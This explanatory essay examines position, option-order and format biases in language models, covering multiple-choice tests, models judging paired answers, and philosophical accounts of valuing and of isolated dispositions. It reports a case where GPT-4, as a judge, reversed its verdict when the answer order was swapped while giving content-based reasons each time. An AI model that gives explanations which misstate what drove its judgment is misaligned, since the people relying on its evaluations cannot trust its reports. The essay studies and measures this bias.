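# Position, order and format biases in language models as isolated regularities

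## What makes a disposition isolated

Large language models often pick an option partly because of its position in a list. Many also favour answers that are long, or that have headings, bullet points and bold type, more than those features justify. Researchers call these tendencies biases and study them mostly because they distort tests and rankings. Philosophers can also contrast them with cases where someone values what they choose, because a model can favour the first of two answers strongly and consistently while hardly ever treating first place as a merit.

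In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, two chatbots' answers, X and Y, to a question about business etiquette in Japan. With X shown first, GPT-4 preferred X, calling it more detailed and pointing out that it covered dress code and language, which Y left out. With Y shown first, GPT-4 preferred Y, calling it more detailed and pointing to its advice on titles and eye contact. Both lists of merits are accurate, since each answer contains tips the other lacks, but X cannot be both more and less detailed than Y. The instructions had told GPT-4 not to let the order of the answers influence its decision, and neither explanation mentions order. Newer models still do this. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that grade other models' writing, the graders kept their verdict after the order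 was swapped in only 64.8% of comparisons on average.

### How a language model chooses and judges

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict very large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. When the text includes a list of options, the model computes its probabilities from the options, their letters and their order. Reordering the list therefore gives the model a new input, even when a human reader would call it the same question.

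Zheng and colleagues use a multiple-choice question about what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. It has four options, lettered A to D, and the first is that the money supply will increase. A tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters, or read the chosen letter from a written reply. If the tester moves the money supply option from first place to third, its letter usually changes too. A change in the model's answer may therefore come from the option's place (position bias), its letter (label bias) or both, and the combined effect is called option-order bias.

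People also use language models to grade open-ended writing, which has no answer key. In pairwise judging, the model reads a question and two answers, then says which answer is better or declares a tie. The prompt in the etiquette case asked the model to consider factors such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, and to give a short explanation before its verdict. Zheng and colleagues also had models score one answer at a time on a scale from 1 to 10. This prevents the model from favouring the first or second answer, but it can miss small differences between good answers. Testers check a pairwise judge with the swap test, in which they give the model the same pair in both orders and see whether its verdict follows the content or the position.

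In these studies, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. GPT-4 thus tended to pick better answers and also tended to pick earlier ones, but its explanations described only the tendency to pick better answers.

### Dispositions and valuing

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when certain conditions hold. Dry sugar is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Jahn and Beck's *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (2023) borrows a formula from earlier work on belief, in which an object or agent will enter state S, or is likely to, if condition C holds. In the etiquette case, C is receiving two answers of similar quality, and S is choosing the one on top. The formula does not require a mind, so it applies to sugar, people and language models.

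The tendency must belong to the model and not just to the test set-up. Comparisons between models used as judges suggest that it does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a clear lean towards the first answer in one OpenAI model and a weaker, statistically uncertain one in a sibling model under the same protocol, though it used only 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a starker contrast, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned heavily towards the second answer while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no lean on the same material. The term "position bias" therefore covers opposite tendencies in different models.

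Valuing something involves much more than having a disposition. It means caring about the thing in a way that shows in choice, deliberation and, on many accounts, emotion and judgment. Samuel Scheffler, whose account Jahn and Beck examine closely, lists four elements: a belief that the thing is good or worthy, a susceptibility to emotions about it, a tendency to experience those emotions as deserved, and a tendency to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. For example, someone who values a romantic partnership will accept a setback at work for its sake, respond emotionally to the partner's good and bad luck, and give the partner's needs special weight.

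Jahn and Beck distinguish two views of how valuing relates to dispositions like these. On the surface account, valuing a thing is just having enough of the characteristic behavioural, emotional and deliberative dispositions. On the layer account, valuing is a mental state that represents the thing as valuable, and the dispositions are effects of that state and evidence for it.

Jahn and Beck give the example of Barak, a devoted partner who slides into depression. He stops working through quarrels, feels little when things go well or badly for his partner Abby, and no longer considers her needs when he makes decisions. If asked, he still says sincerely that he values the relationship. The surface account implies that he has stopped valuing it, because he has lost almost all the dispositions. A defender of the layer account can reply that his sincere assertion is good evidence that the underlying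 state has survived. Jahn and Beck do not choose between the accounts, because they think the choice depends largely on whether people want the concept of valuing to give deeper explanations of behaviour or to guide expectations about how someone will act when it matters.

A judge with position bias is close to the reverse of Barak, since it has some of the behaviour and none of the avowal. On the surface account, the case that it values the first answer is weak. Jahn and Beck allow that a person may lack some of the dispositions, or have them only faintly, and still value something. But they think the absence of a whole class, such as all the emotional ones, could be enough to rule out valuing, and they add in a footnote that a single disposition most plausibly does not amount to valuing. They have in mind "a whole zoo of dispositions", and a lean towards the first answer is only one disposition.

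The layer account leaves more room for the possibility that a model values first place. If valuing is an inner representation, a model could in principle represent first place as valuable and show it only in its verdicts. But a lone tendency is weak evidence of such a representation, because it can have many other causes. Zheng and colleagues suspected two, patterns in the training text and the fact that these models process text from left to right. Versions of the layer account differ over what the representation is. For Michael Smith, to value something is to believe that one has reason to pursue it, while David Lewis held that it is to desire to desire it. On either version, one would expect some trace of the state in what the model asserts about first place or about what it would like to be drawn to. Without such a trace, the layer account does not rule out that the model values first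 place, but it gives little reason to think so.

Desiring something may require less than valuing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire treats dispositions to act as desire's only essential feature. On this theory, if Nora tends to get herself tea, she desires tea, whether or not she has warm thoughts about it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which applies theories of mind to language agents (language models equipped to plan and act), quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Read literally, this might mean that a position-biased judge desires that the first answer win, at least if the judge would also use other means to that end when it had them. *AI Wellbeing* calls such views narrow dispositionalism and contrasts them with wide versions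 that also count dispositions to have conscious experiences.

The standard objection to the view that motivation is sufficient for desire is Warren Quinn's imaginary "radioman", who turns on every radio he finds switched off, although he sees nothing good in having it on. Quinn thought this urge gave the man no reason to act, and many philosophers doubt that it is a desire at all. Pineda-Oliva defends the view against this objection in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*. Even if he is right, his conclusion is only about desire, so one can grant that the judge has a thin desire for whatever is placed first to win and still deny that it values first place.

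### Access and inferential integration

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, offers a way to describe what an isolated disposition lacks. Many psychological states help to cause our beliefs without being beliefs themselves, and he called these subdoxastic. For example, English speakers can tell at once whether a new sentence is grammatical but usually cannot say how. Something in them stores information about grammar and helps to produce the judgment. Depth perception works in a similar way. When people are shown two patterns of random dots, one to each eye, they see a patch float forward if it has been shifted sideways in one of the patterns. Some state in them registers the shift, but they can report only that the patch looks nearer.

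His third example is the closest to a biased choice. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found the girl in the retouched photograph more attractive. They could not explain why, and generally could not find any difference between the pictures.

Stich thinks beliefs have two features that these hidden states lack, access and inferential integration. A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will assert it if asked, can report that she believes it, and can become conscious of it. Beliefs are also what he calls "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. For example, a linguist might believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, Chomsky is badly mistaken. If she also believes that the rule holds, she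 will conclude that he is mistaken. If the rule is merely stored in whatever mechanism processes her language, she will not draw that conclusion from it, because the stored rule is used for processing language and connects with little else.

The photographs show why Stich needs both marks. Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if an experimenter had asked about them, so the information was not completely inaccessible. Stich replies that the question would lead a man to form a new belief rather than uncover an old one. Until then, the state that registered pupil size stayed cut off from the rest of his thinking. If he came to believe that the earlobes in one photograph were enlarged, he would not combine that with the information about the pupils and conclude that the retoucher had changed several features.

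The distinction also applies to preferences, except that preferences combine with beliefs to produce further preferences, plans and advice, whereas beliefs combine with other beliefs to produce conclusions. A judge that valued first place for its own sake could suggest moving a losing answer up when asked how to improve it. It might also object to shuffling the answers, because that would assign first place by chance, or look for the answer in first place in a list of three or ten. If a judge does none of this and only leans towards the first of two answers, the lean resembles the stored grammatical rule. Stich's mark of access applies only in part. A tester can observe whether a model reports a preference, but whether language models have conscious access to their preferences remains an open question.

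Models may even have something like his hidden states. A position flip occurs when swapping the two answers changes which one the judge prefers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could predict whether a judge's verdict would flip, using only the judge's internal activations when it saw the pair in one order. This worked for all four judges, and better than prediction from outward signs combined. The activations may show only that the comparison is close, and close comparisons flip more easily. Still, a model can contain information about how easily its verdict would flip without using it in the explanation it writes.

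An isolated regularity is a stable disposition that none of its bearer's related judgments, explanations or self-descriptions support. An integrated disposition fits with its bearer's judgments, reasons and self-descriptions, and they support it.

### Degrees of isolation

Few real dispositions sit at either extreme. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But her Black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, she is more surprised when one of them says something clever, and the bias affects her grading and her view of job applicants. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are intellectually equal or that she doesn't. He takes a belief to be a cluster of dispositions to act,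 feel and think in certain ways, and people can have part of a cluster. He compares this to a computer that runs well except after a print job. A careful owner would say when it crashes instead of calling it stable or unstable.

He also distinguishes broad deviations from narrow ones. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes that the floor will hold him. His trembling departs from that belief at only one point and doesn't affect his inferences. Juliet's bias, by contrast, shapes her judgments about particular people and her expectations in conversation. So a disposition is less isolated the more of its bearer's inferences and judgments it affects, even when the bearer disowns it. By this measure, position bias looks more like the trembling, so long as it appears only in verdicts on ordered options. A lean towards long answers is harder to classify, because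 a model may also hold that detail makes an answer better, and that judgment could partly support the lean.

Schwitzgebel says Juliet could know all about her bias and be trying to get rid of it. Her knowledge gives her access to the bias but does not commit her to it. A model that says it may be prone to position bias would likewise be reporting correctly on itself, and its report would not be a reason to choose the first answer.

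Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues that the states people voice are also only patchily connected to the rest of the mind. His baseball fielder sees the ball struck and runs to the right spot but cannot say where it will land, although he could repeat the coordinates if someone told him. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that language models declared on a questionnaire with their choices in scenarios and found only a weak match, as it did for human participants. This is the reverse of an isolated regularity, because the self-description matches little of the behaviour. *STONIC* (2026), a method for profiling the values of models, compares ratings, choices and generated language. Option order changed the choices, and the data supported claims about behaviour in each format but not yet a single account of what a model values across all of them.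 How far this weakens isolation as a criterion is a question for later, but a tester has to look for integration in each case rather than assume it.

### Four tests

Four questions make the idea of support concrete enough to test on a model. In them, "the feature" means whatever the disposition responds to, such as being listed first, the letter A, length or bold type.

1. Does the model judge that the feature counts in an option's favour? A tester can ask this in general terms, with no pair of answers in view: is an answer better for coming first?
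2. Does it cite the feature as a reason when it explains a choice?
3. Does it describe itself as caring about the feature? Admitting to a tendency is not enough, for the reason that Juliet illustrates.
4. Does it defend the preference when someone shows it the evidence, for example two of its own verdicts that changed with the order?

The first two questions correspond to the belief that a thing is good and the tendency to treat facts about it as reasons, both of which are on Scheffler's list. The question about self-description draws on Stich's mark of access. The question about defence tests whether the preference can connect with the model's other judgments once the facts are stated. For example, a person who values punctuality and learns that she marks down late applicants will usually say that she meant to. Many accounts of valuing also include emotion, but none of the four questions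 covers it, because there is no agreed way to test a language model for it.

Results will often be mixed, and a disposition may pass only one test. Passing all four would not prove that a model values the feature, since a model can produce the right sentences for other reasons. A disposition that fails all four consists only of the behaviour. In the etiquette case, GPT-4 plainly failed the second test, because it gave detail and breadth of coverage as its reasons and never mentioned order.

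### Rational support and causal influence

The tests concern rational support, meaning a judgment or reason that would count in favour of the choice, rather than the cause of the choice, which can easily be different. GPT-4 wrote its explanation before its verdict, so the order of the answers may have affected the verdict through the explanation. Perhaps first place made the merits of X more prominent, GPT-4 listed those merits, and the list led to a verdict for X. Position bias would then have influenced the reasoning throughout, yet the reasoning contains no claim that an answer deserves to win because it comes first. The listed merits support choosing X wherever it appears. People can do the same thing. Shoppers in a well-known experiment chose among identical stockings partly by their place on the table, then praised the quality of the fabric.

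The swap test helps separate the two. The text of X was the same in both orders, so if the tips on dress code were enough to make it the better answer, GPT-4 should have chosen it both times. The verdict changed, so the reasons GPT-4 gave cannot fully explain its choice. They could still be sincere, in whatever sense a model's statements are, and they could still have contributed to the verdict.

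Gilbert Harman made a similar point about belief. He argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that the early states in this process must be beliefs because inference relates only beliefs. Stich was willing to grant that these states take part in inference, but he argued that a state can do so and still have too few connections with the rest of a person's thinking to be a belief. Position bias can likewise feed into a model's reasoning every time it judges a pair without being one of the model's values.

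Sometimes, though, position does supply a reason. If a search engine has sorted a list by relevance, the first entry is more likely to be useful, so a model would have a good reason to pick it. That reason depends on a belief about how the list was made, not on a preference for first place itself. Shuffling the options, or showing each pair in both orders, removes it.

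## Option-order bias in multiple-choice answers

In a well-made multiple-choice test, an option's position gives no clue to whether it is correct. A model's preference for one position or letter is therefore not justified in the way it would be with a sorted list. Because these tests have an answer key, testers can measure how much the preference raises or lowers the number of correct answers.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the answer options given to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and InstructGPT, and found large gaps in performance. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, report these gaps as 13% to 75%, while *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports them as 13% to 85%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed the gaps to the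 options' positions, which they thought mattered when a model was unsure between its leading candidates. For GPT-4 with five options, the effect was largest when the two leading candidates were at A and E, and smallest when they were at A and B.

### Telling letters from places

In an ordinary question, label bias towards A and position bias towards first place look the same because A is listed first. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions, nearly twice as often as chance. D was also the last option, so it is unclear from that run whether the system favoured the letter or the position. A model biased towards the letter A would still favour it at the bottom of the list, so it would be wrong to say that the model prefers whatever comes first.

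In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. (This is not the team behind the etiquette test.) They studied 20 models, and began by moving the options while keeping the letters in their usual order. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, Meta's Llama-30B answered 53.1% of questions correctly in the original order. It scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always at A and 41.2% when it was always at D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did best with the correct answer at C (74.2%) and worst with it at D (60.9%). Both models have option-order bias, but this experiment can't show whether letter or position causes it, because moving an option changes both.

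Two more experiments separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. In one, the researchers shuffled the letters, so that a list might run C, A, D, B from top to bottom. A model biased only by position would then stop favouring any particular letter. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the options' texts, so that only position could cause a bias.

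One measure of this bias is how much a model's accuracy varies with the letter of the correct answer. Accuracy is calculated separately for questions whose answer is A, B and so on, and the standard deviation of these accuracies is close to zero for an unbiased model. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of the model's bias came from the letter labels.

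The pattern held for most models, but Llama-30B still had a strong lean after the letters were removed, and in two Llama 2 models the lean grew slightly on some tests. Removing the letters also changes the task. For open models, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole option texts, and accuracy usually fell.

Position had a larger effect in newer tests. On the legal questions in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), bias depended more on position than on the option letters. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model they had already trained to resist both biases, changing only the letters or only the order. Changing the order disturbed its answers slightly more on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Neither bias is the larger one in every model.

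### PriDe: separating the letter from the content

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, which treats the probability that a model gives a letter as the product of two terms:

P_observed(letter) = P_prior(letter) × P_content(option at that letter) ÷ Z

The prior is how strongly the model favours the letter, whichever option it labels. The content term is how strongly the model favours the option, whichever letter it has. Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

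To estimate the prior, PriDe rotates the options so that each appears at every letter once. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's observed probability over the rotations. Since every letter is paired with every option, the content terms add the same amount to each letter's average. Any remaining difference between letters comes from the prior.

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. The model's prior is 0.6 for the letter A and 0.4 for B, and based on content alone it gives X 0.7 and Y 0.3. When X is option A, the observed probability of A is 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.12), or about 0.78. When Y is option A, it is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39. Averaging the logarithms of the observed probabilities for each letter across the two orders and converting back gives about 0.55 for A and 0.37 for B, which is the same ratio as 0.6 to 0.4. Dividing the observed probabilities by this prior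 and rescaling recovers 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y.

The researchers found that a model's prior preference for certain options was fairly similar across subjects, so they could estimate it on about 5% of the questions and apply the estimate to the rest. Because each letter normally appears in the same position, this prior combines label bias and position bias.

The equation comes close to a formal description of an isolated regularity, since the prior for a letter doesn't depend on the content of the options. But the method assumes this independence, and the success of the correction is only indirect evidence for it. When PriDe changed an answer, the model's confidence in the original answer was usually low, and the new answer was typically one of its top two choices. The lean toward certain letters thus seems to matter mostly when the model is unsure which option to choose. A weak preference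 would have the same effect, so this alone doesn't rule out a preference.

### Flip rate and positional skew

A model can change its answers often without favouring any letter, or change them rarely but nearly always in favour of A. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how a common measure of bias mixes these behaviours. They ask each question once per rotation, so that every option appears at every letter equally often. They then calculate each letter's share of all the answers and take the standard deviation of those shares, which is the pooled spread. Under these balanced orderings,

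pooled spread = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew is the standard deviation, across letters, of the share of answers each letter receives, computed only on those questions. Only questions that flip can make the overall shares uneven, because when a model always picks the same content, that content appears under each letter once and the answers are spread evenly over the letters.

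*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) gives an example of a flipping question from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model. The question is which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the correct answer is flashlights and extra batteries. The ordinary model chose flashlights in all four rotations of the options. A version that stored its weights less precisely, to save memory, answered A in all four, whichever option was there.

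Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions by content and always answers A to the other 20. Asking each question with its options in four rotated orders produces 400 answers. The 80 questions contribute 80 answers to each letter, and the 20 questions contribute another 80 to A. A therefore receives 160 of the 400 answers (40%), and each other letter receives 80 (20%).

A's share is 15 points above an even 25% and each of the others is 5 points below, so the pooled spread is √((0.15² + 3 × 0.05²) ÷ 4), or about 0.087. The flip rate is 0.20. Among the questions that flip, every answer is A, so the skew is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4), or about 0.433. The product of the flip rate and the skew, 0.20 × 0.433, is about 0.087, the same as the pooled spread.

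A second model might flip on 40 questions but favor A less strongly, choosing it for 62.5% of those answers and each other letter for 12.5%. Its overall shares would also be 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, so the pooled spread would be the same even though twice as many of its answers depend on order.

Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that flip rates, which measure how often a model changes its answer when the options are reordered, fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips occurred mostly on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. The skew toward particular letters followed the model's estimated prior for letters. Corrections like PriDe mainly reduced this skew, while combining the answers from an order and its reverse mainly reduced flips. Part of that reduction in flips came from the model settling on one wrong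 option.

A high flip rate is therefore poor evidence that a model prefers a place or letter. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study using the US law school admission test, small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers after the options were shuffled. Gains and losses roughly balanced, which suggests random variation more than a consistent preference. The Korean study mentioned earlier found that responses to 7.8% of items switched between answering and abstaining when only the order changed, but using a single fixed order shifted the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points. To find a stable preference for a letter or place, a tester also needs to measure how far the answers skew towards it.

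### How large the bias is in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They put the correct answer at A in every one of about 14,000 MMLU questions, then repeated the test with it at B, C and D. They measured the gap between each model's accuracy at its best position and at its worst. The models either answered directly or first reasoned step by step. For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, the researchers used a translated sample of 1,425 questions per language.

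The table gives the gaps in percentage points, measured with the models' extended thinking switched off. The last column shows the worst result among the four other languages.

| Model | English, direct | English, direct, after five examples | English, step by step | Largest gap in another language, step by step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12.8 (Chinese) |
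| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 27.5 (Japanese) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but the trend is uneven for direct answers in English, where Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4 has a wider gap than DeepSeek-V3.2. Step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect. It narrowed the gap in six of the eight models, left it unchanged in GPT-5.2 and widened it slightly in DeepSeek-V3.2. Models with a small gap in English did not always have a small gap in other languages.

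Thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, were least affected by option order. Li and colleagues describe them as nearly immune. Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking made V3.2's accuracy more even across option positions, while V4 had little bias to remove.

Other results suggest that reasoning does not always reduce this bias. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to think step by step, its bias on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 points. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used questions with no correct answer and found that reasoning increased or reversed the bias of four small models. NeuronFeed summarises a study in which reasoning models showed more position bias as their reasoning grew longer. In the full DeepSeek-R1, that bias was very small overall but larger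 in the longest quarter of its responses.

Option-order bias usually weakens when a model works out the answer before choosing. This counts slightly against the idea that models value a particular letter or position, since longer deliberation would give a model that valued the letter A more chances to take that into account. The evidence is limited, though, because a person who liked the letter A would also set that preference aside in an exam with a correct answer.

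### Bias that high accuracy can hide

A small gap can also mean that the questions were too easy to reveal a bias. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, gave four commercial models questions from five MMLU subjects with the answer options in every possible order, making 24,000 calls. The bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, too few answers changed for the test to find a pattern, and below it, the model's general difficulty with the questions obscured the bias.

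Arithmetic explains part of this ceiling. A question that flips must receive a wrong answer in at least one rotation, so the flip rate cannot exceed the number of options multiplied by the error rate, as Ok and colleagues note. A model that gets 99% of its answers right across all rotations of a four-option test can flip on at most 4% of the questions, however strongly it leans towards A on those.

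Tamba concludes that when leading models show no bias on standard MMLU, the bias should be treated as unmeasured rather than absent. That applies to the smallest gaps in Li and colleagues' results. Still, MMLU can reveal bias in a very capable model, since DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 8.1 points when it answered directly. Reasoning may have removed that bias, or it may have led the model to answer so many questions correctly that few remained for the bias to affect.

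A model might lean towards A whenever the content leaves it unsure, even if an easy test never makes it unsure. Such a test couldn't distinguish it from a model without that tendency. Harder questions, on which the same model is right about 80% of the time, would be a better test.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) offers some evidence that the bias towards early options can disappear. It studied models that choose among lettered answers to questions about videos, and the less accurate models showed more of this bias. But one weak model accounted for most of that trend. Among the capable models, accuracy and bias were unrelated.

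### Where the bias comes from

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to build each token's internal representation from other tokens in the text. Usually a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The representation of option A therefore contains nothing about B, C or D, while the representation of D can draw on A, B and C. Swapping the answers listed under A and D changes the information available for representing each one. The model uses these representations to predict its answer, so the probabilities it assigns to the letters can change too.

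Transformers also use position encodings, which mark each token's position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argue that backward-only attention and position encodings are the only parts of the design that produce position bias. They tested a Llama 3 model that had to find an answer in one of 20 documents. Backward-only attention generally favoured documents far from the end of the prompt, while the most common kind of position encoding favoured those near the end. MIT News reports a theoretical analysis in which backward-only attention favours the beginning of a text even when the training data do not.

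This explains how order can affect an answer, but not why models with similar designs favour different positions. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) tested models in five languages and found that Qwen favoured late positions, contrary to the common claim that language models favour early ones.

Training data are a second source of this bias. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "A" may be a more frequent token in English than "D", which could raise its probability regardless of the options' content. The mix of answers in training questions can also lead a model to favor certain letters. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on questions with either two or ten options, then tested them all on ten-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the ten letters. The models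 trained on two options chose A and B too often, while those trained on ten spread their choices almost evenly.

This experiment shows that training can make a model favor certain options, but letter frequencies cannot explain every difference between models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that Llama models of different sizes, trained on the same data, did not consistently favor the same options. They suspect that the data interact with the order of training, model size and other settings.

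The prompt can add its own bias, because testers often put a few solved questions before the real one, and the answers to these may fall on some letters more often than others. After five solved examples, Qwen3-1.7B's gap in Li and colleagues' test rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 10.1. In the 2023 experiments, Llama-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it after five. If most of the solved answers are C, a model might use that pattern to predict that the next answer is also C. As with a sorted list, this would not imply a preference for the letter itself.

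### Whether order-dependence is unavoidable

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) claim to prove that models with backward-only attention must depend on order. This seems to conflict with the nearly even results of DeepSeek-V4 and the thinking models.

Their proof uses a quantity they call positional privilege, the total attention that a position receives from itself and all later positions. They argue that privilege always falls from the start of a text to its end, so reversing a text moves its first token from the most privileged position to the least. They also assume that a model's output depends on both content and position. If reversing a text never changed the output, they reason, the output would depend only on which tokens the text contained, which contradicts this assumption. They conclude that reversing at least one text must change the probability of some output.

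Most of this conclusion already follows from the assumption that output depends on position. The result is also weak, because it requires only that one such text produce a difference above zero. If a reversal changed the probability of the correct letter from 0.990 to 0.989, the theorem would hold even though the model's answer stayed the same. Reversing every token would also scramble the question, whereas reordering four options leaves each one intact. The theorem does not imply that the model will choose the first option.

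The argument about privilege also has a gap, because it holds only if later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared, and the stated assumptions do not guarantee that. In a three-token text, for example, the second token could attend mostly to itself and the third mostly to the second, in which case the second position would receive more attention than the first.

The theorem is therefore compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who measured accuracy, not tiny changes in probability. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, but they measured how an irrelevant number influenced later estimates, not how often reordering the options changes a multiple-choice answer.

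They also prove that removing order effects exactly by averaging requires using every possible order. The number of orders grows very fast with the number of items, but four options have only 24. Wang and colleagues instead changed the attention, letting separate passages attend to each other in both directions and arranging them by calculated relevance rather than by their order in the prompt. They proved that the output then cannot depend on the order of the passages. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers only attention restricted to earlier tokens.

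Training can reduce the effect without changing the attention mechanism. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues rewarded models for choosing the same content when the options were reordered. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the average share of the 24 option orders in which a Llama model gave its most common answer rose from 82.5% to 92.9%. An unmodified transformer may always be slightly sensitive to order, but nothing in its design forces it to favour the letter A or to change many of its answers when the options move.

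## Position bias when a model judges two answers

There is usually no answer key for comparing two open-ended answers, X and Y, so testers rely on the swap test, which shows the judge the same pair in both orders. The judge replies A to pick the top answer and B to pick the one below. If it prefers X for its content, it will reply A in one order and B in the other. If it replies A both times, it has picked whichever answer came first.

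### Three measures of the effect of order

The simplest measure of position bias uses how often the first answer wins. In a full swap test, each answer appears once in each position, so an unbiased judge should pick the first answer in half of its verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report the absolute difference between the actual share and one half. This win-rate gap does not show which position the judge favours.

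The flip rate, here the share of pairs on which the winner changes when the order is swapped, can reveal an effect that the win-rate gap misses. Suppose two judges each see 100 pairs in both orders, and each picks the same answer in both orders on 70 of them. On the other 30, one judge always picks the answer shown first. Answers shown first then win 70 + 60 = 130 of its 200 verdicts, or 65%, so its win-rate gap is 0.15. The other judge picks the answer shown first both times on 15 pairs and the answer shown second both times on 15. Answers shown first win 70 + 30 = 100 of its 200 verdicts, so its gap is zero, although both judges have a flip rate of 30%.

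Some flips have nothing to do with order, because a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt. To account for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each original prompt twice. Their measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change after a swap minus the share that change after plain repetition. If the balanced judge in the example changes 25 verdicts in 100 when the tester repeats the prompt, its excess is 5 points, and chance could account for most of its flips. If it never changes a verdict on repetition, its excess is 30 points, and order does affect its verdicts even though it has no overall preference for either position.

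The excess can understate the effect of order, because a chance change can undo one caused by the swap. Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a judge that changes 10 verdicts in 100 by chance and an alteration that would change 20 by itself. If the two are independent, chance reverses 2 of those 20 and changes 8 of the other 80. The tester sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, subtracts the 10 expected by chance, and gets 16 instead of 20. The excess never overstates the effect, provided that chance changes verdicts as often after a swap as on a repeat.

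As with multiple-choice answers, showing a preference for one place takes a measure of the lean as well as a count of flips.

### From the first reports to 21 judges

In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described position bias in the study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that testers still use. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that a team led by Peiyi Wang also catalogued the bias that year and proposed judging each pair in both orders to reduce it. Norman and colleagues put the flip rates in Wang's study and a later one at 25% to 50% across a range of models.

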